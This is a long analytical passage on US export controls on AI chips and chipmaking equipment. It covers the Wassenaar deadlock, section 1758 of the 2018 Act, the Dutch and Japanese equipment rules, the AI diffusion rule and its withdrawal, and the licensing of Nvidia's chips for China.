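The members have continued to amend the lists, and after each plenary the chair publishes a two-page summary of the year's results. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) mentions new controls on supersonic flight technology and a type of submarine motor, and updated controls on high-performance computers. The next year's changes were closer to the subject of the chip rules. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023) reports updated controls on high-performance electronics and new controls on equipment for producing "certain electronic components", which it does not identify.

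Changes since then have been smaller. In 2024 the members added controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and on a technology for making metal powders used in industrial 3D printing. For chipmaking, the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) reports only a clarification of the entry on certain coated wafers. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) describes updates to the entries on lasers, cameras and seabed surveying equipment, and the removal of some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. For the first time in these four years, the chair did not mention any newly adopted control. The 2026 plenary was due in Vienna in December, with South Korea as chair.

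An update can loosen a control as well as tighten it. In 2025 the members raised the energy density above which rechargeable battery cells are controlled, according to the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, so fewer kinds of cell now need a licence. None of the four summaries mentions AI chips or a control aimed at China. The summaries give only examples of what the members agreed, but they would probably have included a worldwide agreement on AI chips.

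The summaries also omit the proposals that failed. According to *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter in SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, several proposed additions failed because Russia vetoed them. In response, a growing number of governments have put the blocked items on their own lists.

The EU has gone furthest in making this a common practice. Some member states used national legislation to control emerging technologies on which the regimes could not agree. In June 2025 the member states agreed to apply those controls across the EU, and on 8 September the European Commission adopted a new common list that included them. The EEAS presents this as a way to protect EU controls from deadlock in the regimes.

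Such controls are difficult to classify because the governments concerned discussed the items in a multilateral regime, and in many cases wanted the regime to list them, but the controls are based on national or EU law. They are best described as plurilateral, although an entry on the EU list directly binds exporters in 27 countries, which no Wassenaar decision does. They are also a useful precedent for the United States, because they show that countries that value the regimes highly have decided that one member's veto should not prevent the others from acting.

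The deadlock extends beyond Wassenaar. The Missile Technology Control Regime held no plenary in 2025 because its members could not agree on a chair. Disagreements in the Nuclear Suppliers Group again prevented a public statement. SIPRI nonetheless found no significant effort to dismantle any of the regimes, and their members continue to make modest changes to the control lists.

### Why allies cannot simply copy a US rule

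An ally that agrees with a US control may lack the legal power to adopt it. Under the 2018 Act, BIS can control almost any item for a broad range of security and foreign policy reasons. Most allies built their export laws around the regimes. Their ministries can require licences for items on the regimes' lists, and for some unlisted items that a buyer might use in weapons. Wolf testified in 2021 that, with rare exceptions, these laws do not cover controls meant to address great power competition, technological leadership, supply chain security or intellectual property theft. A ministry that wants a control only to preserve the American lead in computing may have to ask its parliament for a new law.

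Russia's invasion of Ukraine showed how narrow these powers were. The European governments and most other allies wanted to restrict exports to Russia quickly, but Wolf reports that they generally had to use their sanctions laws because their export control laws did not allow it. That option depends on governments being willing to impose sanctions, and none of the allies was prepared to sanction China over chips.

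Some countries' laws permit an export control only if it is based on an international effort, so even a non-binding text can help provide that basis. In 2021 the United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway began an initiative to keep surveillance technology from governments that abuse human rights. About two dozen governments have since endorsed its voluntary code of conduct, and Casey suggests this may enable more of them to introduce controls for that purpose.

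The Netherlands and Japan had more freedom to impose controls without Wassenaar's agreement than Wolf's general account implies. Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation allows a member state to control items that are not on the common list for reasons of public security or human rights, and the Dutch government relied on national powers of this kind for its 2023 rule on chipmaking equipment. Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act allows the government to require licences for goods whose export could undermine international peace and security. Both governments had to justify their rules on security grounds, and both rules describe the controlled machines in technical terms without naming China.

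Such laws work well for controlling a list of machines but less well for the other US restrictions. Shortly before the two governments announced their controls, Wolf expected them to leave out restrictions on their own citizens' work in Chinese chip factories, and anything like the US Entity List. Dutch and Japanese engineers could then continue to provide services that American engineers could not. Wolf wanted the G7 countries to agree on minimum standards for national export control laws, including the power to act against a particular country, buyer or activity without a decision by one of the regimes. Without such powers, even an ally that wants to match US policy may be able to do little.

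### The proposal for a fifth regime

If the four regimes cannot control the technology adequately, the countries that make it could set up another. The idea is nearly as old as Wassenaar. In 1999 a House committee investigating technology transfers to China called for a new agreement modeled on CoCom, but critics dismissed the proposal as politically unworkable. Interest faded after the attacks of September 2001, when the United States turned its attention to terrorists and other non-state groups, and revived around 2020.

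The best-known recent proposal is *COCOM's Daughter*, a 2022 article by Wolf and Emily Weinstein, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It called for a core group of allies to form a regime alongside the existing four. The new regime would handle traditional weapons controls that Russia was blocking, and matters outside the old regimes' remit, such as economic security and human rights. Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, took a similar position in February 2023: "I believe we need a fifth mechanism outside the existing ones."

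Many who replied to Wolf and Weinstein politely explained why the plan would fail. Officials were already overstretched, and no government had a clear idea of which technologies or countries the regime should include. Countries that traded heavily with China feared retaliation. Some foreign commentators saw no reason for their countries to join, since their own companies could profit while the United States restricted only American ones. Other sceptics preferred to reform Wassenaar.

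The most persuasive objection was that governments do not need a new institution. Sceptics argued that governments' interests change quickly, so separate deals for each technology and target are better. Such deals suit chipmaking equipment particularly well because three governments control most of the important suppliers. A regime of twenty countries would add seventeen that have little to restrict but might still demand a say. Governments also needed separate deals when CoCom existed. From 1984, the United States and Japan, later joined by Canada, coordinated limits on supercomputers that went beyond CoCom's controls.

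Wolf and Weinstein replied that cooperation that begins in an emergency fades unless governments build it into their laws and routines. Later events partly support both sides. According to SIPRI, Western governments' arms embargoes on Russia became less coordinated in 2025 after US policy changed. Wolf and Weinstein had feared this kind of fading, but it also fits the sceptics' view that common interests do not last. A regime might have slowed the change in US policy by obliging the United States to explain itself to its partners, but it could not have prevented the change unless its members had given one another power over their decisions.

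The United States seems unlikely to accept such a power. Under CoCom's rules, a member needed unanimous consent to sell its most sensitive goods to a target country. A new regime with the same rule for AI chips would have let the Netherlands or Japan veto Washington's decision to allow Nvidia's H200 into China. Without a veto or a rule against undercutting, the regime would be a smaller Wassenaar whose members agreed on lists faster but had no more control over sales. For equipment, the sceptics have the stronger argument as long as the three governments remain willing to cooperate. The case for a regime is stronger for technologies that firms in many countries can supply, because a series of private deals would soon become unmanageable.

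By December 2026 no fifth regime of this kind existed. The EEAS lists five regimes in its latest annual report, but only because it counts the Zangger Committee, an older nuclear export group, separately from the Nuclear Suppliers Group. SIPRI finds that governments increasingly create new controls alone or through other frameworks. Wolf and Weinstein proposed a standing forum in which allies would negotiate controls. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would instead give allies a deadline to match American equipment controls.

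## The Act's procedure for new technologies, and why the 2022 chip rule did not use it

Section 1758 of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4817) sets out a procedure for controlling a new technology before any regime has listed it. US agencies identify the technology, the Commerce Department controls it, and the State Department asks the relevant regime to control it too. In October 2022, BIS controlled AI chips and the newest chipmaking machines by another route, which carried no specific duty to approach a regime, although both seem natural candidates for the section 1758 procedure.

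### From identification to the three-year review

Section 1758, as codified, requires the President to run a "regular, ongoing" process for several departments to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The section does not define "emerging" or "foundational", and since May 2022 BIS has called everything the process identifies a "Section 1758 technology". The agencies must leave out anything already classed as a "critical technology" under five clauses of the statute on foreign investment reviews, presumably because Congress saw no need to identify a technology that another list already covered.

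The agencies must consider how the technology is developing abroad, how controls might affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread to foreign countries. This is stricter than section 4813(a)(6), which lets officials impose a control without first assessing foreign supply. Identification must also include a notice and comment period, in which the government publishes its plans and gives companies and others time to respond.

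The Secretary of Commerce then "shall establish appropriate controls". The Secretary may choose how strict they are but must, with some exceptions, at least require a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo. Arms embargoes count, so this minimum covers China. One exception is that the Secretary need not require a licence when a US company sells a finished item that it generally offers to its customers. Section 1758 would therefore have allowed, but not obliged, the Secretary to require a licence for ordinary sales of AI chips.

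The Secretary of State then "shall propose" that the relevant regime add the technology to its list. The tool that Wolf and his colleagues created in 2012 had a similar condition. No other provision of the Act ties a unilateral control so firmly to an attempt to make it multilateral, but Congress set no deadline for the proposal.

If the regime has not listed the technology within three years of the proposal, the head of the responsible agency "may determine whether national security concerns warrant the continuation of unilateral export controls". The better reading is that the control does not lapse if the agency head does nothing. Congress wrote "may" and did not provide for the control to end without a determination. It knew how to write an expiry date, because the export control laws that preceded the 2018 Act had them. One could argue that a control may continue only if the agency head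 makes the determination, since otherwise the clause would do very little. The three years run from the date of the proposal, so if the State Department never makes a proposal, the review never falls due.

### The transistor software rule of August 2022

Eight weeks before the chip rule, BIS issued a section 1758 control on a closely related technology, software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors. A transistor's gate switches the current in a narrow channel on and off. In this design the gate encircles the channel, which gives better control of the current as transistors shrink. According to BIS's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022), the design is key to making chips at 3 nanometres and below, and chips that use it can run 50 percent faster than those built with older methods. Engineers use the software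 to turn a description of a circuit's logic into the layout file that a factory needs to make the circuit.

The same rule covered two materials for high-power electronics, gallium oxide and diamond, and a combustion technology for gas turbines. Wassenaar's members had agreed in December 2021 to control all four technologies, although the pandemic had disrupted their meetings. BIS found that the four also met the criteria of section 1758, and it published the controls on them before the other changes that Wassenaar's members had agreed. It had given similar priority to recently developed technologies from the 2018 plenary (BIS 2019).

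The August controls were multilateral from the start, and BIS titled its press release *Commerce Implements New Multilateral Controls* (2022). Under section 1758, the United States imposes a control first and proposes it to the multilateral regimes afterwards, but here the order was reversed. The State Department had nothing left to propose, and the three-year clause had no role. The August rule shows that section 1758 can work smoothly when a regime has already agreed, but it doesn't show what happens when a regime refuses.

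BIS put three of the four controls into effect on the day it published them, without inviting comments first. It delayed the fourth, on the transistor software, until 14 October and allowed 30 days for comments. Its industry advisers had asked for a chance to comment on that control because one design program can serve many kinds of chip, and exporters might not know which versions needed a licence. BIS said the comments might also help it draft future proposals to Wassenaar.

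Listing the technologies under section 1758 also expanded the range of foreign investments that companies must report to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, as indicated by the title of Cleary Trade Watch's *New Export Controls on Semiconductor and Gas Turbine Engine Technologies* (2022).

### Urgency as the reason for another route

In the October rule, BIS (2022) called the licence requirement for AI chips a "new unilateral RS control". "RS" stands for regional stability, which the regulations treat as a foreign policy ground. BIS promised to replace the unilateral control with the multilateral one if a regime adopted controls on the same technology. It made a similar promise about chipmaking equipment, but it did not commit to asking a regime to act in either case.

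BIS said it would not issue a section 1758 rule, which would have included a notice and comment period, because of "the urgent need for this rule to counter China's actions". This explanation is a single sentence under the heading on chipmaking equipment. BIS may have meant it to cover the chips too, since it refers to "this rule", but the passage on chips mentions only "immediate concerns" about China's use of them.

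The rule was urgent, at least for equipment. According to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, Chinese chip companies were buying machines as fast as they could because they expected new controls. BIS argued in its revised chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), that even a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key machines and stockpile parts for supercomputers. A public comment period would have warned those buyers, since a slow process can signal to firms that controls are coming, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes.

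Section 1758 would not necessarily have caused the delay, because it lets Commerce use "interim controls", for example by informing a company that it needs a licence. BIS could reply that this power applies only to technologies the agencies have already identified, and that identification includes the comment period, so no interim control can come before the comments.

However, BIS had not followed that sequence in August, when three of the four controls took effect at once. It later wrote that it publishes section 1758 rules as proposals first, except when they implement multilateral agreements, but section 1758 contains no such exception. If BIS could lawfully control gallium oxide before taking comments, the comment requirement alone does not explain why it could not have done the same with an etching machine.

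Urgency also does not explain why the agencies could not have started the section 1758 procedure once the controls were in force. BIS invited comments on the October rule after issuing it and received 43. A year later it revised the controls in two rules, one for chips and one for equipment, and again issued them before taking comments. By then China could no longer stockpile the machines BIS had already controlled, though it could still have rushed to buy those the new rules added.

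### Whether the United States went to Wassenaar

Many commenters on the October rule objected that Congress preferred multilateral controls. One argued that BIS should have obtained Wassenaar's approval before the equipment controls took effect. BIS replied in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) that it was working with other departments to obtain formal regime agreement "for all new controls". It added that the threat justified control "pending adoption through the Wassenaar Arrangement" and that the Act allowed such action in some circumstances.

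BIS made its clearest commitment to seek multilateral controls when it responded to a comment about the numbering of the new entries on the Commerce Control List. The commenter wanted them moved from the "000" series to the "900" series because they were unilateral, which would have changed 3A090, the entry for AI chips, to 3A990. BIS refused because "these items will be submitted to the Wassenaar Arrangement for adoption as multilateral controls". This went well beyond the promise of October 2022, but the future tense suggests that the United States had still not submitted the items a year after the first rule.

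The public record does not make clear whether the United States did so later. The plenary chairs' summaries don't settle the question because they leave out failed proposals. The United States may have proposed controls on the chips and met a Russian veto, or it may have decided that there was no point in proposing them.

Officials seem to have put their main effort into working outside Wassenaar. CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* reports that soon after the October rule, BIS announced that it would propose the same controls to other countries that make chips, materials and equipment, whereas most Wassenaar members are not major suppliers. In September 2024, BIS added a framework to its regulations for controls that the United States and its allies adopt outside any regime, as Covington's *US Implements Plurilateral Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls*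 (2024) describes. This framework let BIS treat a control as shared without a Wassenaar decision.

If the agencies had used section 1758 and the State Department had proposed controls on the chips and machines at the plenary that opened on 30 November 2022, the three years before a review would have ended in late November 2025. If the proposal came only after BIS's statement of October 2023, the review would fall in late 2026 at the earliest.

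On 8 December 2025, about a week after the first of those dates, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent. In January 2026 BIS made certain chips eligible for case-by-case review, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), but it kept the licence requirement. The government was therefore reconsidering its policy at about the time a review would have come due. The announcement set the terms for selling one chip, whereas a section 1758 review would have raised the question of whether national security still justified a control that the United States maintained alone. The control would have continued if an agency head had answered yes or declined to answer.

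### Was it evasion?

The case against BIS starts with its own descriptions of the technology, which come close to meeting section 1758's test that a technology be essential to national security. BIS has called both AI chips and the controlled machines critical for developing advanced weapons, and the machines "essential to producing advanced-node ICs" (integrated circuits). By not identifying the chips and machines under that section, the government avoided having to weigh foreign development of them, hold a comment period, make the mandatory proposal and face a possible review. If BIS can avoid these requirements whenever it considers a matter urgent, they will seldom apply to the most important unilateral controls.

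The State Department could have sent Wassenaar a proposal and kept the control even if Wassenaar rejected it, because Congress wrote the three-year clause for cases where a regime fails to act. This weakens the argument that futility excuses the lack of a proposal. There is some support for expecting a proposal to fail. CSIS (2025) judges the existing regimes "neither sufficiently flexible nor fast" enough for the controls that the United States has placed on China, and Russia's veto supports that view. But the clause also weakens the accusation that BIS evaded section 1758, because the procedure was unlikely to end the chip controls and BIS had little reason to avoid it apart from the delay.

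Defenders of the rule can also cite section 4817(g), which states that nothing in "this chapter" limits the President's authority under several named statutes "or any other provision of law relating to the control of exports". "This chapter" means the whole 2018 Act, so the "other" provisions are most naturally read as those outside it. BIS named the 2018 Act as its authority for the October rule, and the clause would help defenders more if BIS had relied mainly on emergency powers.

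The general powers in sections 4812 and 4813 offer a better defence. If they allow BIS to add items directly to the Commerce Control List, as its defenders maintain, BIS did not need to use section 1758, which does not describe its procedure as the only way to add items. BIS also wrote in 2023 that imposing controls without first proposing them was consistent with its authority under the Act.

This defence makes the duties in section 1758 largely optional. Under this reading, Congress would have written a detailed procedure for new technologies and left BIS free to ignore it. The section would still have some purpose, because it obliges the agencies to keep looking for technologies they might otherwise overlook, but that does not settle whether a court would accept the reading.

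Section 1758 could not have supported the whole October rule, because it authorises controls only on the export, reexport and in-country transfer of identified technologies. BIS relied on section 4812(a)(2) to restrict the help that Americans may give to advanced chip factories in China, even when no US product is involved. The complaint about section 1758 therefore applies mainly to the new list entries for chips and machines.

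The last defence is that section 1758 excludes "critical technologies". If that category includes items on the control list for regional stability, the chips and machines fell into it as soon as BIS listed them on that ground, and section 1758 no longer applied. But this would let BIS avoid the procedure simply by choosing a particular reason for control. A more sensible test is whether a technology was already on one of the excluded lists when the agencies considered it, and the new entries for chips and machines did not exist before October 2022. BIS did not rely on the exclusion in its explanation, either. It pleaded urgency, which would have been unnecessary if it had believed that section 1758 did not apply.

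## How much agreement lay behind each chip and equipment rule

BIS called its October 2022 licence requirement for AI chips "unilateral", and the equipment controls were also unilateral at that time. Over the next two years, the Netherlands and Japan adopted controls on many of the same machines. No ally has done the same for AI chips, although BIS has since extended the chip controls to more processors, more countries and, in November 2026, computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

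The difference depends largely on who makes each product. Washington wanted the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict Dutch and Japanese machines, some of which contain little American technology. American companies design the leading AI chips, and Taiwanese factories make them with American tools and software, so US rules on foreign-made goods cover them without another government's help.

### October 2022: the United States moves first

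BIS set a two-part threshold for requiring a licence to export AI chips. The first part was a score, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it was processing. A chip that performed 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scored 4,800, which just met this part of the threshold. The second part was the speed at which the chip exchanged data with other chips, which matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once.

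For equipment, BIS created a list entry for specialised machines that deposit metal on a wafer. It also required a licence for any item under its jurisdiction that the seller knew was going to a Chinese factory making advanced chips. "Advanced" meant processors at 14 nanometres or below, working memory at 18 nanometres or below, and storage chips with at least 128 layers. The restriction on Americans' help applied to the same factories.

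The chip controls affected far more transactions than the equipment list did. BIS expected about 1,700 extra licence applications a year, 1,600 of them for chips and computers and only 50 for the newly listed machines. It would normally refuse them, but it promised to decide case by case when the buyer was a factory in China owned by a company from the United States or a friendly country. This concession mattered to the South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers with plants there.

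No ally had a matching rule when BIS acted. Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, defended the decision three weeks later at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. The transcript, *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (CNAS, 2022), contains the fullest case an official made at the time for moving first.

Estevez said that national security required the United States to act when it did. He said the allies knew the rule was coming ("No one was surprised when we did this") and that Washington expected them to follow. In the negotiations, they had kept telling American officials to make sure the United States had "skin in the game", and Estevez called the rule a "down payment". He expected a deal soon but declined to set a public deadline for it.

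He also argued that moving first carried little immediate risk because only American firms made the "11 or so tools" on the new list. ASML or Tokyo Electron might develop their own versions in time, but he expected to have an agreement before they did. Estevez accepted the reasoning behind Congress's warning about widely available goods. He said that stopping an American firm from shipping something "ubiquitous in the world" would not reduce the threat.

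Some companies that commented on the rule disputed the claim about American-only tools. One told BIS that a listed machine could be available from foreign manufacturers. Another pointed out that the entry on tungsten deposition described equipment that factories had used for more than twenty years and that buyers could find outside the United States. A year later BIS rewrote the tungsten entry more narrowly. Estevez was probably right about the most advanced machines, but BIS's original list seems to have included some that had foreign competitors.

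The claim that nobody was surprised is weaker support, because it shows that the allies had notice of the rule, not that they agreed to it. Allen and Benson (2023), in *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, describe the sequence much as Estevez does. The United States designed the controls after consulting key allies and then imposed them alone, which they call "a major diplomatic gamble". If the allies had refused to follow, American toolmakers would have lost sales in China while their rivals gained time to replace them.

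CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) asks whether the United States should have spent longer persuading its allies to join. The United States reached an understanding with Japan and the Netherlands less than four months after issuing its own rule, but the second of their two national rules took effect only on 1 September 2023. If BIS had waited for both, the American controls would have started almost eleven months later. BIS might have shortened that delay by announcing its rule together with the allies in January 2023, but China's toolmakers and chip factories would then have had the winter to stock up.

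### The understanding of January 2023 and the rules that followed

US, Dutch and Japanese officials reached their understanding in Washington in late January 2023. They published no text and at first would barely confirm that an agreement existed. Outsiders can only infer its contents from the rules the Netherlands and Japan adopted afterwards, and cannot tell what each government promised about licences.

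The Dutch government told parliament on 8 March that it would control exports of certain chipmaking machines, and Japan announced similar plans on 31 March. Japan's rule, which took effect on 23 July, covers 23 types of equipment for cleaning, coating, heating, etching, patterning and inspecting wafers. Exporters need an individual licence unless the buyer is in one of 42 friendly countries. The Dutch rule took effect on 1 September. It covers ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, which print patterns through a thin layer of water, and some machines that deposit very thin films, which are ASM International's main business. The Dutch government had already kept ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, out of China since 2019 by not granting a licence.

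Each government concentrated on machines that its own companies made rather than simply copying the American list. This was sensible, since a Dutch control on a machine that only Californian firms sell would achieve nothing. The three lists were therefore closer in purpose than in wording. Together they covered many steps in making an advanced chip, even where no single machine appeared on all three.

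The two governments did not match the rest of the American rule. They adopted no control on AI chips and no general ban on supplying advanced Chinese factories. As Wolf had predicted, they also did not restrict their citizens' work at those factories.

The three governments had similar control lists but were not obliged to refuse the same sales. ASML held a Dutch licence to ship some of its newly controlled machines to China until the end of 2023, months after the rule took effect. The American government wanted to stop those sales. The Dutch government partly revoked the licence shortly before it expired, which affected a small number of Chinese customers.

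Japan and the Netherlands both expanded their controls in 2024. In April, Japan announced that it would control scanning electron microscopes for examining chips, technology for gate-all-around transistors, and quantum computers. In September, the Dutch government extended its lithography control to two older ASML models. By then the equipment controls were plurilateral in the ordinary sense, because three governments had agreed on a common approach and kept adding to it.

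### The two rules of October 2023

BIS revised its own controls on 17 October 2023, this time in separate rules for equipment and chips. The equipment rule brought the American list closer to the Dutch and Japanese lists. BIS removed the entry it had created a year earlier and moved the contents into its long-standing entries for chipmaking machines, in part because it expected a multilateral regime to adopt the same controls. It also added machines and parts, including some that the Dutch rule already covered, such as pellicles, the thin membranes that protect the patterned masks used in EUV lithography.

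BIS added a control on etching machines that remove material almost atom by atom, explaining that they came only from members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. It had dropped an older control on dry etching machines in 2015 because countries outside the arrangement also sold them. A control shared by the members could therefore work, but the effect of a US-only control would depend on what Japan did, since Tokyo Electron also makes etching machines.

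The rule also put pressure on the Netherlands. A foreign-made machine normally falls outside US export rules if American parts make up less than a set share of its value. BIS reduced that share to zero for one class of immersion lithography machine going to advanced chip production. The class covered machines with an overlay, the accuracy with which a machine lines up one layer of a chip with another, of more than 1.5 but no more than 2.4 nanometres. The Dutch control stopped at 1.5. BIS promised not to apply the zero threshold if the exporting country had the machine on its own control list.

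When the Dutch government listed those machines in September 2024, ASML began applying to The Hague instead of Washington for licences. The rule was formally a matching control by an ally, but it mainly determined which government would handle the licences, because the Dutch had not been free to leave the machines uncontrolled.

In response to comments, BIS did not deny that parts of its policy were still unilateral. When one commenter noted that no ally had told its citizens, as the United States had, that helping a Chinese factory make advanced chips might support weapons of mass destruction, BIS did not name a country that had. It responded by exempting Americans who work for companies based in the United States or a closely allied country, unless Chinese or other embargoed owners hold a majority. The exemption let an American engineer at a Dutch toolmaker do much of what Dutch colleagues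 already did, which reduced friction with allied companies but did not lead any ally to restrict its own engineers.

Many commenters argued that the controls encouraged foreign companies to "design out" American parts. BIS answered that it had narrowed some entries and would consider how easily a buyer could replace an American item. It also gave toolmakers from the United States and friendly countries until the end of 2025 to find alternatives to certain suppliers in China. BIS could make these concessions to companies without any other government's agreement.

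The chip rule covered more processors and more countries than its predecessor. Nvidia had responded to the 2022 threshold by selling Chinese customers processors with slower connections to other chips. BIS rewrote the threshold so that those processors also needed a licence. It also extended the licence requirement from China to dozens of other countries, such as Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, to make it harder for Chinese buyers to obtain chips through them. BIS would normally approve applications to export to most of these countries, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

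No allied government adopted an equivalent of either change. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products would replace American ones. BIS said it "shares concerns" about unilateral controls that put US companies at a disadvantage, and its remedy was to make the controls as narrow as possible. Another commenter quoted Jake Sullivan's aim of keeping as large a lead as possible and argued that the United States would struggle to keep one if it alienated its allies. BIS replied that it had been discussing the controls with allies and would keep reviewing them, but it did not report that any had agreed to control chips.

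One commenter proposed that if BIS could not persuade allies to adopt similar controls, it should temporarily allow civilian sales wherever foreign suppliers offered substitutes of adequate quality and in sufficient quantity. BIS did not accept this, and said only that it would make appropriate changes in light of "multilateral and/or effective plurilateral controls" and any signs that companies were designing out American content. By then BIS evidently regarded plurilateral agreement as a possible substitute for a decision by one of the regimes.

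### September 2024: an exception for countries with equivalent controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned that idea into a rule on 5 September 2024. According to its *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024), the rule covered technologies on which the United States and its partners had reached "broad technical agreement". These included quantum computers, certain advanced chipmaking machines, technology for gate-all-around transistors, and equipment for printing metal parts, but not AI chips.

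The rule requires a licence to send these items to any country except those that have adopted equivalent controls. BIS calls this exception Implemented Export Controls, or IEC. A country can qualify for some items and not others, and BIS publishes a table showing which. If Japan, for example, controls a type of electron microscope in the same way as the United States, an American company can ship the microscope to Japan without applying for a licence, and Japanese law restricts the buyer from sending it on to China. If another ally has no such control, American exporters still need a licence to sell the microscope there.

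The exception gives foreign companies a reason to ask their own governments for a matching control. Unlike the zero threshold for lithography machines, it rewards a government for adopting a rule that it helped to discuss, though a country that stays out still faces delays and paperwork.

Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Issues New Advanced Tech Controls, Including for Quantum Chips* (2024) names Canada, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain among the countries that had announced controls before BIS did. ArentFox Schiff's *Qualms About Quantum* describes the first list of eligible countries as close western European allies, Australia and Japan. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing, and Quantum Computing Items* calls the result "a new plurilateral control regime". That may overstate it, since the countries have no common institution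 and BIS decides which of them qualify. But unlike the 2022 controls, these were plurilateral from the start.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the rule by citing the Act's preference for coordination and said that it was harmonising its controls with those of like-minded countries. It acknowledged that the relevant regime did not yet control the technologies and that, under section 1758, the United States "shall pursue" their addition to the regime's list. BIS still put the controls into force at once on national security grounds and invited comments afterwards. This is hard to reconcile with its explanation in October 2022 that urgency ruled out a section 1758 rule, because two years later it accepted the duty to approach a regime and still acted immediately.

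### December 2024: more machines, and memory for AI chips

On 2 December 2024, BIS added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three kinds of software, and put 140 organisations on the Entity List. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that supply data to an AI processor fast enough to keep it running. Without this memory, the processor is of little use for large AI models.

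The Commerce Department presented the package as part of a joint effort with allies, a description that fit the equipment controls better than the memory controls. BIS exempted exports from about thirty countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, from the part of the rule that reached foreign-made machines. It was willing to let those governments control the sales because they already had controls or seemed likely to extend them. In January 2025 the Dutch government announced further controls, mainly on equipment for measuring and inspecting chips, effective 1 April. The equipment controls thus combined restrictions agreed with allies and American ones that some allies matched later or not at all.

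The December rule's restriction on high-bandwidth memory was unilateral, even though most of the supply was in South Korea, a US ally. Three companies make almost all of this memory, and two of them are South Korean. South Korea had no matching control on sales to China, so the restriction depended on American rules applying to Korean products.

CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export* (2025) finds that allies' narrower export laws explain only part of such gaps, because most allied governments can impose at least some controls on advanced chips and equipment that no regime has listed. Those that do not may also lack the officials to enforce a control, or may not want one. For AI chips, unwillingness seems likely to matter most, because a government whose country has no rival to Nvidia gains little by adding its own licence requirement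 to an American one.

### The AI diffusion rule and its withdrawal

The most ambitious chip rule was also the furthest from a shared policy. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued a framework for the worldwide spread of advanced AI. It expanded the controls on chips and added controls on model weights, the numbers produced by training an AI system (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025).

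BIS wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious users while giving reliable countries and companies access to it. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, access to large clusters of chips would depend on a buyer's willingness to accept safety and security measures. Eighteen close partners would face few limits, while most other countries would receive chips under quotas or through approved data centre operators. China and other embargoed countries would remain largely cut off.

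The framework's favoured group of 18 included the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, but the framework did not require them to control AI chips themselves. The United States used it to sort foreign buyers, and placed some allies in the less favoured group. Poland, for example, was not among the 18, although it belongs to both NATO and the European Union, and goods generally move freely between it and Germany, which was among them.

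Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it. It argued that the framework would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. BIS came close to admitting that the rule had too little foreign support, but it blamed the previous administration and did not propose to negotiate a common version. It did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026.

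The withdrawal of the diffusion rule ended one unilateral scheme but left the older chip controls, also unilateral, in force. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance confirming that a company based in China, or with a parent based there, needs a licence to receive advanced chips even in another country. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* traces this requirement to the October 2023 rule, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) says that the guidance removed an ambiguity created by the diffusion rule's withdrawal.

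### Nvidia's chips for China

From April 2025 the government made a series of decisions about individual Nvidia products. It first told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to sell China the H20, a processor Nvidia had designed to stay within the October 2023 limits. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and in August President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of the revenue. In December the government decided to allow sales of the more powerful H200, this time for 25 percent.

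BIS wrote a policy for such sales into its regulations in January 2026. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount sold to customers for use in the United States. The exporter must also show that the Chinese orders will not use factory capacity needed for American customers. The buyer must screen its own customers, because a Chinese data centre could otherwise let a prohibited military organisation use the chips remotely.

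An independent laboratory has to test every shipment before it leaves the United States, to confirm that the chips match the exporter's description. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires applicants to list remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, including users whose ultimate parent company is based there. These conditions concern American supply and security. The cap on exports to China depends only on sales in the United States, even though allied buyers compete for the same chips.

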